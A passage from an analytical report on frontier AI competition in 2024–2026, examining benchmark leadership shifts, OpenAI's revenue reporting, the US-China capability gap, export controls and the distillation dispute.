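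But GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's best model. In September OpenAI had released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On the ECI o1-mini scores 136.6, almost seven points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or nearly six months of progress at the later pace. Kahn noted this exception, writing that OpenAI kept an edge in reasoning "for the moment". OpenAI held that edge for more than five months and raised its best score by another six points in that time. The claim was accurate for GPT-4o, but the headline was about the company, and a reader who saw only the headline would have had the wrong idea of how OpenAI would do over the next half-year.

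The same review contained a more accurate forecast, that an open alternative would surpass o1 across a range of benchmarks within a year. In July 2025, a model in Alibaba's open Qwen3 series scored 145.0 on the ECI, against o1's 142.7.

### Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2

OpenAI's best model fell behind Google's when Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and in early December Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Whether Google lost the lead that day depends on the edition of the ECI. The table compares Epoch AI's earlier scores, which include models up to December 2025, with its mid-2026 scores. The ranges are 90 percent intervals.

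| Edition | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models up to December 2025 | 153.99 (151.50–159.37) | 152.03 (148.77–157.16) | Google, by 1.96 |
| Mid-2026 | 153.43 (150.88–160.43) | 153.75 (151.23–160.30) | OpenAI, by 0.32 |

The ranking reversed in one of Epoch's routine recalculations, without either company doing anything. The later edition also scored GPT-5.2 Pro separately, at 154.72, while the earlier one had given all versions of GPT-5.2 a single score.

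The evidence changed less than the reversal suggests. If the intervals are treated as independent and normally distributed, Gemini 3 Pro's chance of being the better model fell from about 70 percent on the earlier scores to a little under 50 percent on the later ones. At 14 points a year, Google's lead in the earlier edition amounted to seven weeks of progress, and OpenAI's in the later one to about eight days.

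A report that Google "lost the lead" in December 2025 would therefore be false on one set of Epoch's scores and true on the other. "OpenAI drew level" is a better description and fits both. A claim that a company lost its lead needs to state the minimum margin that counts as a lead and the edition of the index used.

### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026) announced a study of how long models stay at the top of the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. From then until the end of June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

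The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead having "changed hands 17 times" since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The 17 include that first takeover. More importantly, Epoch counts models, so the total also includes times when a company's new model replaced its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5.

The lead changed much less often when counted by company. On the mid-2026 scores, an OpenAI model ranked first from 12 September 2024 to the end of June 2026, except for two periods of about three weeks each when Google led. The first was in March and April 2025, and the second was between the releases of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

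That count is also fragile. Epoch treats any increase in the top score, however small, as a change in the lead, and says that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. OpenAI stayed ahead of Anthropic by 0.3 points in February 2026, when both companies released models on the same day, and by 0.3 points again in June. A small recalculation could put Anthropic ahead in either period. The scores also leave out restricted models such as Mythos Preview.

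The median time a new leader stays in first place is seven weeks, so it has roughly even odds of losing that place within two months. Losing first place is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong at a company. The evidence would be stronger if the company's next major model also failed to reach the top, or if the number of months it lagged behind the leader grew over several releases. Neither happened to Google in 2025, but Meta and xAI both fell far behind.

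### Meta and xAI

Stratechery described an "apparent five alarm fire" at Meta in mid-2025. Llama 4 had disappointed people when it came out that April, and more so once they discovered that Arena's visitors had voted on a different version from the one released. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was personally recruiting researchers with offers worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

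Epoch's scores support the alarm about Meta. Llama 4 Maverick has an ECI of 133.0, a level that OpenAI had passed with o1-mini almost seven months before Maverick's release. Maverick then remained Meta's best model in Epoch's scores for a year, so by early April 2026 Meta's lag had grown to almost 19 months.

Meta's Muse Spark ended this on 8 April 2026. It scores 154.6, just below GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. That single release cut the gap by 15 months. People who said in mid-2025 that Meta was behind were right, and Meta fell further behind for most of the next year, but predicting from that trend that Meta was finished would have been wrong.

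xAI shows a similar decline, with better data at the start. Grok 4 had the same ECI as o3 when it came out in July 2025, at 147.1, which put xAI less than three months behind. The company's Grok 4.3 Beta of April 2026 scores 148.9. xAI had gained less than two points in nine months, while the best score had risen from about 147 to almost 158. OpenAI had passed Grok 4.3's level with GPT-5 more than eight months before.

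Four months later, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported that both companies had defied "early obituaries". Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and just below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Meta was competing mainly on price, with cheap models, including one small enough to run on a laptop.

Axios also quoted people who were less convinced. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, said he wouldn't say that the two companies had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a Meta employee thought the company's models were still behind. They had a point, because xAI had matched a model that OpenAI was about to replace with GPT-6, which came out in September. Musk promised that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" within weeks, but that was a prediction about his own company's product. The August evidence supports only a return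 to the leading group on one index at one date.

### Companies that did not return

Google, Meta and xAI are a misleading sample because all three still had the means to compete. A fair count also has to include companies that disappeared from the comparison.

Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, announced a model in March 2024 that it claimed was close to GPT-4. Later that month Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and what remained of the company turned to selling software to businesses. In 2022 Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion, which Stratechery lists among the products that began the current period of AI. Stability AI's founder resigned as chief executive in March 2024, when the company was short of money, and several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left to start a rival. Claims in early 2024 that the two companies were in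 trouble were correct, and neither has regained its former standing.

Unlike the other companies, Apple never had a frontier model. In mid-2025 Stratechery described it as "nowhere near the cutting edge" in either models or products. In January 2026 Apple announced that it would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. This decision confirms the judgment about Apple's models, but it doesn't show that Apple's business was in decline. Stratechery had argued that AI did not immediately threaten that business, because people use ChatGPT and Claude on their iPhones.

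Money from another business seems to matter a great deal. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and brought in its chief executive to lead Meta's recovery. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX, which agreed to pay $60 billion for the programming tool Cursor. Inflection and Stability AI had no comparable source of money. But money isn't enough. Stratechery listed no frontier model for Microsoft in mid-2025 and rated Amazon's "poor", although both companies are extremely rich. They had chosen to work with OpenAI and Anthropic instead. These few cases suggest at most that a rich company that keeps trying has a good chance of catching up, and that a start-up that loses its staff or runs out of money does not.

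Predictions of success have also failed. In January 2023, Stratechery rated Microsoft "the best placed of all" because of its partnership with OpenAI. Two and a half years later, Stratechery reported that the partnership had frayed, Bing had gained little from AI, and newer products had overtaken Microsoft's programming assistant. It also reported that Google had done better than it had expected and Apple worse.

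### Departures of staff

Reporters often cite departures as a sign of decline. In August 2026, Axios described an "exodus" of top AI talent from Google, including its chief scientist, but did not report how many people had left or how many Google had hired. Without those numbers and the size of the workforce, it is hard to tell an exodus from ordinary turnover, because AI companies constantly recruit from one another.

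Earlier cases suggest caution about inferring decline from staff departures. Kahn's newsletter of October 2024 also covered turmoil at OpenAI, which had just lost Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, and Barret Zoph, who led the team that refines models after their initial training. OpenAI nevertheless kept its lead on the ECI for another five months. The departures may still have done harm. Models take months to develop, so o1 probably owed much to people who had already left, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have released if they had stayed. For the same reason, Google's return with Gemini 4 Argon a few weeks after the Axios article is weak evidence that its own departures didn't matter.

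### ChatGPT's share of users

Stratechery wrote in mid-2025 that ChatGPT had won the consumer market and was more likely to extend its dominance than to lose it. Within a year its share had fallen from above half to the 46.4 percent that NDTV Profit reported, though no competitor had displaced it.

At a 50 percent share, ChatGPT has as many users as all its rivals combined. At 46.4 percent, the rivals have about 1.16 times as many (53.6/46.4). Their combined total therefore grew 16 percent relative to ChatGPT's, whether ChatGPT's own total rose or fell. This is a real but moderate relative decline for ChatGPT. Most of the competition came from Gemini and Claude, since Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Meta AI each had less than 5 percent.

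### OpenAI's revenue from August to December 2026

Revenue is harder to follow than users, because the published figures come mostly from unnamed people and use different methods. Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026) recalls that in late April the *Wall Street Journal* reported OpenAI had missed its internal targets for both revenue and users. The report was right about the targets, and revenue growth in the second quarter was modest by the industry's standards, at 18 percent. But revenue rose by about half in the third quarter, so the report was a poor guide to later growth.

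Reports of OpenAI's run rate in those months don't form a single series. Bloomberg's figures appear in Mint's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) and Teleborsa's *OpenAI, rumours* (2026). Reuters' figures appear in CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* and Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reprints the *Journal*'s December article.

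| Report | Run rate | Applies to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, August, recalled by Mint | More than $40 billion | August | Probably adjusted to match Anthropic's method |
| Reuters, 29 September, in CNA | Nearly $70 billion | September | One unnamed source |
| Reuters, 8 October, in Business Standard | Almost $50 billion | September | One unnamed source on what OpenAI told investors |
| Bloomberg, October, in Teleborsa | $70 billion or more | End of December | Forecast, from unnamed sources |
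| Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, November, in Hindustan Times | Close to $50 billion | End of September | On the record |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 3 December, in Hindustan Times | $50 billion | End of November | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |

Two of these figures describe the same month and differ by $20 billion. The *Financial Times* found the reason, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. Anthropic counts sales of its models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google as revenue, while OpenAI leaves such sales out. Investors who wanted to compare the two raised OpenAI's figures to match Anthropic's method, which produced the $40 billion estimate for August. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), OpenAI told investors that its revenue had grown by 70 percent, and they then applied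 that growth to the $40 billion.

The result is $68 billion, the number CNBC reported, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Adjusting for different accounting is reasonable, but the multiplication probably counted some growth twice, because CNA's source measured the 70 percent from the beginning of July and a figure for August would already include any growth since then. The reports also differ somewhat on the adjustment. CNBC's source described the extra money as gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia, not as sales through cloud providers.

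Third-quarter revenue is consistent with a run rate of $50 billion on OpenAI's own method, but not with $70 billion. If the run rate reached $50 billion after growing by 70 percent, it began the quarter at about $29 billion, which is plausible because second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion comes to $27 billion a year. The average over the third quarter would then be about $40 billion a year, or $10 billion for the three months. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* also gives third-quarter revenue as $10 billion, citing an earlier *Journal* report. A rise from $41 billion to $70 billion would have brought in closer to $14 billion.

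This also means that the drop from "nearly $70 billion" to "almost $50 billion" was a correction, not a loss of sales. Subtracting August's $40 billion from September's $50 billion doesn't give a month's growth either, because the August figure includes an adjustment that the September figure lacks.

The claim that revenue then stopped growing comes from the *Journal*'s article of 3 December. The Standard, Infobae and others only repeat it, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. The September figure behind the claim is solid because Friar gave it publicly, but the November figure depends on the *Journal*'s unnamed sources. Infobae points out that OpenAI's statement to the newspaper mentioned advertising and new opportunities in cybersecurity but did not address the weak response to its new model. Revenue probably did stop growing, though this is less certain than the number of headlines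 might suggest.

The explanation for the slowdown is weaker. The *Journal*'s sources blamed much of it on a disappointing start for GPT-6.2. OpenAI introduced that model on 17 November, according to Gupta in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. It could have affected the last two weeks of the two-month period but not October. OpenAI also mistakenly undercharged most users for GPT-6.2 at first, which may have delayed some purchases of extra usage. The company has not disclosed whether the error had a material effect.

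Whether OpenAI had "stalled" also depends on the comparison. Its run rate of $50 billion was almost 20 percent below its internal outlook, which implies a target of about $62 billion. But even if the run rate stayed at $50 billion through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion, 25 percent more than in the third quarter, because the run rate had risen so much by the end of September.

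In its defence, OpenAI pointed to advertising in ChatGPT, which the *Journal* reported had recently reached $3 billion in annualised revenue. That is equivalent to about $8 million a day. Friar explained at a conference that the figure came from a single day, Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, and that it would take a while to become a steady rate.

The $50 billion figure also changes the comparison with Anthropic. Parekh's November scoreboard still listed OpenAI's run rate as about $70 billion, or 86 percent of Anthropic's. At $50 billion the ratio is 62 percent, close to the 58 percent ratio between the companies' quarterly revenues in the spring, so OpenAI was no longer losing much ground but had not caught up. Different accounting exaggerates the gap somewhat. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 percent of what it earns through them,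 and that such sales made up half its revenue in 2025. If that share still holds, deducting those payments would reduce Anthropic's figure by about 8 percent and leave it well ahead.

Investors lowered their expectations of OpenAI but did not abandon it. The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* reports that OpenAI reduced its planned funding round from at least $30 billion, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The lower valuation is still almost 50 percent above the $852 billion valuation from earlier in the year. OpenAI would have had to raise its run rate by 40 percent in December to meet the forecast of $70 billion by the end of that month.

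## Is China catching up with the United States or falling further behind?

China's best AI models are roughly six to eight months behind the best American models on general release. The gap shrank considerably between 2023 and early 2025. Since then it has widened and narrowed with individual releases, and measurements from 2026 don't show a clear trend.

Published assessments vary far more than that. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's annual *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) declared the gap "effectively closed". On 1 May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the frontier. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent for June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covered AISI's comparison of Chinese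 open models with older closed ones, and CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* cites a joint assessment of Kimi K3 by the American and British governments. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate based on computing power instead of test scores, by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

| Source | Date | Measure | Compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
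| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Arena ratings | Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | ECI | Each country's best model | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews.com | June 2026 | Performance | Chinese and American models | 6 percent |
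| AISI, in NDTV | July 2026 | Hacking tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Two governments, in CFR | After July 2026 | Hacking skill | Kimi K3 and American models | About 6 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Performance | Each country's top models | Around 3 percent |
| Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk | Autumn 2026 | Computing power and distillation | The two countries' leading companies | About 6.5 months |
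| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Forecast | Chinese and Western models | Up to 9 months |

In the newest Intelligence Index scores, from late November, the best Chinese model scored 47, 28 percent below the leader's 65. Less than two months earlier, China Daily had reported a gap of 3 percent. The two figures come from different measures, and Artificial Analysis had just revised its index, so the change doesn't mean Chinese models got that much worse.

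### Percentages and months

The same gap can be reported as 6 percent or as seven months. In Epoch AI's scores for December 2025, the best American model, Gemini 3 Pro, had an ECI of 153.99, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, had 145.28. The difference of 8.7 points is 6 percent of the Chinese score. It is also seven to seven and a half months of progress at the frontier's usual rate of 14 or 15 points a year. Most readers would have found the percentage much less worrying or much more encouraging than the number of months, depending on which country they favored.

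Another problem with Stanford's 2.7 percent figure is that Arena ratings have no natural zero. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026) lists ratings of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, from TikTok's owner ByteDance. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of 1,464. If the Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the same 39 points would be 8.4 percent of 464, though neither model would have changed. On either scale, the Elo formula implies that the American model should win about 56 percent of contests between the two.

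That is still a large change from May 2023, when GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). A model with a 300-point lead wins 85 percent of the votes. So "effectively closed" is only a moderate exaggeration for the questions that Arena's visitors ask.

Close ratings based on votes are a poor guide to how models compare on harder work. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) lists OpenAI's best model with a rating of 1,481 in March, only 17 points above ByteDance's, a gap that would give OpenAI 52 percent of the votes between the two. CAISI's tests a few weeks later showed a newer OpenAI model far ahead of DeepSeek's best on hacking, abstract puzzles and long programming tasks.

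Stanford and Epoch AI disagree about whether China has ever led. According to Stanford's report, the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model that February. Epoch AI finds that American companies built every model at the frontier since 2023. On its index, the ECI, R1 scores 139.3, about three points below OpenAI's o1, which came out the month before R1. R1 may well have matched o1 with Arena's voters while solving fewer of the problems that go into the ECI.

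Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage is harder to assess because the published accounts don't show how it was calculated. The gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, the month in which Zhipu released GLM-5.2. ChinaTechNews.com's article mentions LiveBench, a test on which two Chinese models had entered the global ranking. China Daily's 3 percent in October may be a later figure from the same series, since each number was reported as the lowest on record. If so, the gap halved in a few months, but it could widen again after the next American release, since it fell by a third after a single Chinese one.

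### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published the most detailed government comparison. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks were held out, so developers could not have trained on their questions. These were PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI chose all nine benchmarks before it saw any results. The table leaves out one of the American models, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

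| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
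| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, DeepSeek's model was within seven points of GPT-5.5, and on four it beat Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all of the gap comes from the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where it trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points. DeepSeek's technical report left out all three. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier, but on CAISI's set it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

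To combine the nine results, CAISI used the one-parameter version of item response theory and converted the answer to an Elo-type scale. GPT-5.5 got 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800. On this scale, 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

> 3^((1260 − 800) / 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are therefore about 12.5 times those of DeepSeek's model. If CAISI's margins of error are independent, the ratio could be anywhere from 10 to 16. GPT-5.5 succeeds 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, and 58 percent of the time on one that DeepSeek's model solves 10 percent of the time. The gap is much smaller on easier tasks. Where DeepSeek's model succeeds 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99 percent of the time, which is why the two models score almost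 the same on the mathematics contests.

Stanford's 39-point Arena gap, by contrast, amounts to odds of only 1.25 to 1. It is smaller partly because Stanford took its figures before GPT-5.5 came out in late April. Claude Opus 4.6, the American leader in Stanford's comparison, scored 999 on CAISI's scale, which is 199 points above DeepSeek's model and means odds about three times as high. GPT-5.5 accounts for the other 261 points of CAISI's gap.

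There are two objections to CAISI's result. Outsiders can't check PortBench, because CAISI has not released the tasks and by May had only promised a fuller description. CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China and has reasons to prefer a finding that its export controls work.

Secrecy is justified here because it helps prevent contamination. The result also doesn't depend on PortBench alone. ARC-AGI-2 comes from a private foundation, and DeepSeek's model was just as far behind on it. As for bias, CAISI ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also published findings that favour DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The gap is similar on a separate measure, the ECI, where Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in the same month,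 was 5.0 to 7.6 months behind, depending on the counting rule.

Choosing the tests in advance prevents an evaluator from dropping inconvenient results, but it doesn't make the choice neutral. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight, and two of DeepSeek's three weak results come from the only benchmark in their field, so those two results count for more. The average gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro across the nine benchmarks is 14 percentage points unweighted and 20 with CAISI's weights. The widest gap in the table, in hacking, is also one of the less certain numbers, because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks. A lag of eight months is probably towards the upper end of the plausible range for April 2026. DeepSeek's figure of two months is much less credible, because it depends on tests that DeepSeek selected.

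Claims by other Chinese developers should be discounted in the same way. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 as comparable to Claude Fable, but the two governments found it about six months behind in hacking skill. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in code, slightly above the 83.8 percent it listed for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* pointed out in September that nobody had independently verified the result, which covers only one aspect of hacking.

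### The direction of change

*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, June 2026) described the main disagreement in AI security as how quickly China was catching up, not whether it was. Test scores are less conclusive, because the gap between the two countries changes in jumps.

In Epoch AI's scores, China fell further behind the United States in late 2025 but was catching up fast by July 2026. On 25 July 2025, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model with an ECI of 145.3, about two points below the best American models. No Chinese model did noticeably better for the rest of the year. Qwen3-Max reached the same level in September, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December. American companies meanwhile released GPT-5, at 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0, so the gap grew fourfold in five months. Then Kimi K2.6 reached 151.0 in April 2026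 and Kimi K3 reached 157.3 in July, on a slightly later edition of the scores. The scores would therefore have supported opposite conclusions in December and July.

AISI's figures suggest that the gap narrowed somewhat over a longer period, at least in hacking skill. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven by mid-2026. Two ranges don't establish an exponential trend, though one technology executive told NDTV that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" and would soon vanish. Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking, six to seven months, was no lower than AISI's in July. CAISI's trend lines for the two countries show a fairly steady lead of roughly eight months.

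So China has kept pace with a fast-moving frontier, which is impressive but does not narrow the gap. The scores from late November suggest that the gap may have widened again during the autumn, but one revised index and one forecast are too little evidence to call it a trend.

All these figures compare models on release, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk's article notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds two months to the gap, a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check.

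### Chips and export controls

China is behind mainly because it has less computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. Export controls explain much of the difference in production. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. Since December 2024, the United States has also banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026.

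China's own chips are also weaker. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (2 thousand trillion operations a second) in low-precision calculations, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Training a large model also requires fast connections between thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's network had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, though it judged that Chinese hardware was catching up.

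Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall with American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits, and smugglers bring in other chips. Their largest source is chips rented abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers from Beijing flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on rented servers and planned to fly home with it. The American government has since tightened the rules on renting, and Zhipu reportedly delayed some releases as a result. According to CFR, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned chips in Thailand for Kimi K3.

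In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan gave lack of money as a second reason for the shortage. Chinese start-ups have much less capital than their American rivals, so they would struggle to buy as many chips even if the controls were lifted. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) cites private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That comparison leaves out Chinese government money, so the real ratio is probably smaller than 23 to 1.

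### What distillation recovers

With so much less computing power, China should be further behind than it is. The Institute for Progress estimated how much further from the historical relationship between computing power and capability. It found that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. The institute then estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, or half the lead:

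> 13 months − 6.5 months = 6.5 months

On the same scale, 6.5 months is two doublings, so distillation would help Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips, a comparison 80,000 Hours makes.

The result agrees well with the measured gap, but it is sensitive to the size of the computing advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* discusses companies with a tenth of their rivals' computing power. With a tenfold advantage, the same method gives a lead of 10.8 months. Subtracting the 6.5 months recovered through distillation leaves 4.3, which is shorter than most measurements. To explain the longer measured gap, either distillation would have to recover less or something else would have to be holding China back.

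There is little direct evidence on distillation. The institute relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with R1. In one, described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. This shows that distillation can work very well. But the teacher was DeepSeek's own model and the student was much weaker, so the gain may be smaller for a company already close to the frontier.

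There is still good reason to expect distillation to have a large effect. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. A distiller can train on the successful solutions without spending computing power on the failed attempts. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to the institute's conclusion.

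Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, disagrees. He accepts that answers from a stronger model give a new one a useful start on learning to reason, especially if developers add them early in training. But he thinks this is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and he doesn't expect that progress to slow much if American companies cut off access.

Epoch AI's article on companies with little computing power supports part of each position. Ideas that leak from the leaders help the followers, but probably not enough to offset a tenfold difference in computing power. A company that understood a rival's innovation on the day of its release would still need about three months for a new training run. Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spend more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to experiment.

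Part of the disagreement is about what counts as copying. The ChinaTalk piece instead uses the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves effort by staying close behind another. A follower can buy training data and practice environments cheaply some months after American companies paid full price for them. It can also read about methods that worked, or steal secrets. If distillation is only one of several channels, blocking it would have a smaller effect than the institute's figure suggests, because the others would remain open.

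American companies are now running something close to an experiment on the question. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning from users, but in August 2026 an exploit came to light that gave Chinese companies access to it. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved to close the exploit and stepped up their detection of distillers. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence shows that the amount of data harvested has fallen by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI's testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1 percent of attempts, down from 54 percent. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around these measures. Developers can also still see the actions a model takes when it edits files or runs tests, which may be enough to train a programming model. The institute will have been about right if the defences hold and Chinese models fall a year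 behind during 2027, but Beren's view will look better if the gap stays near seven months.

### The charge of copying and the replies to it

Distillation is an ordinary technique that many developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about what CNAS (2026), an American think tank, calls adversarial distillation. CNAS defines this as extracting an American model's abilities at scale, through unauthorised access, for a foreign adversary or companies it controls.

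Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026. According to Toner's (2026) testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* lists over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax and over 3.4 million for Moonshot, which leaves a small remainder for DeepSeek, the best known of the three. In September Anthropic reported a larger total of more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, including 151 million from Alibaba.

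These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. They also measure how much data the companies collected, and a company may collect a lot but gain little from it. Still, some outside evidence is consistent with the accusation. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones, and some have identified themselves to users as Claude or ChatGPT.

Several of China's leading developers reject the claim that distillation explains their progress. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, responded by banning the company's AI division from distilling any outside model, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost said he believed a company copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would struggle to pull ahead, and both explanations could be true. DeepSeek's chief executive,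 Liang Wenfeng, gave a similar warning in July 2024, long before Anthropic's accusation, saying that China would always be a follower unless it became more original.

Zhang's ban suggests that distillation was common enough to need forbidding, but it also shows that Chinese developers disagree about its value. They have also done original work, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory a model needs while it runs. AI Under Heaven describes Chinese companies as the world leaders in efficiency research.

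Another objection is to generalizing from a few companies to a whole country. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, an Interconnected article by a writer who visited most of the leading Chinese developers, including the three that Anthropic had named, complains that people in Washington now speak of China as a whole distilling when the accusation covered three companies out of many. That criticism was fair given the February evidence, but it has been weaker since September, because Anthropic's later accusations include Alibaba, one of the country's largest developers.

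An institute at Fudan University in Shanghai also objected that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillers through the Frontier Model Forum. The three companies had founded the forum with Microsoft to advance safety research, and its published purpose did not include policing competitors. American developers have also trained on data from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 in training its model Inkling. This was legal because Moonshot, which makes Kimi, publishes its models' parameters, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers.

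### Other ways of "winning"

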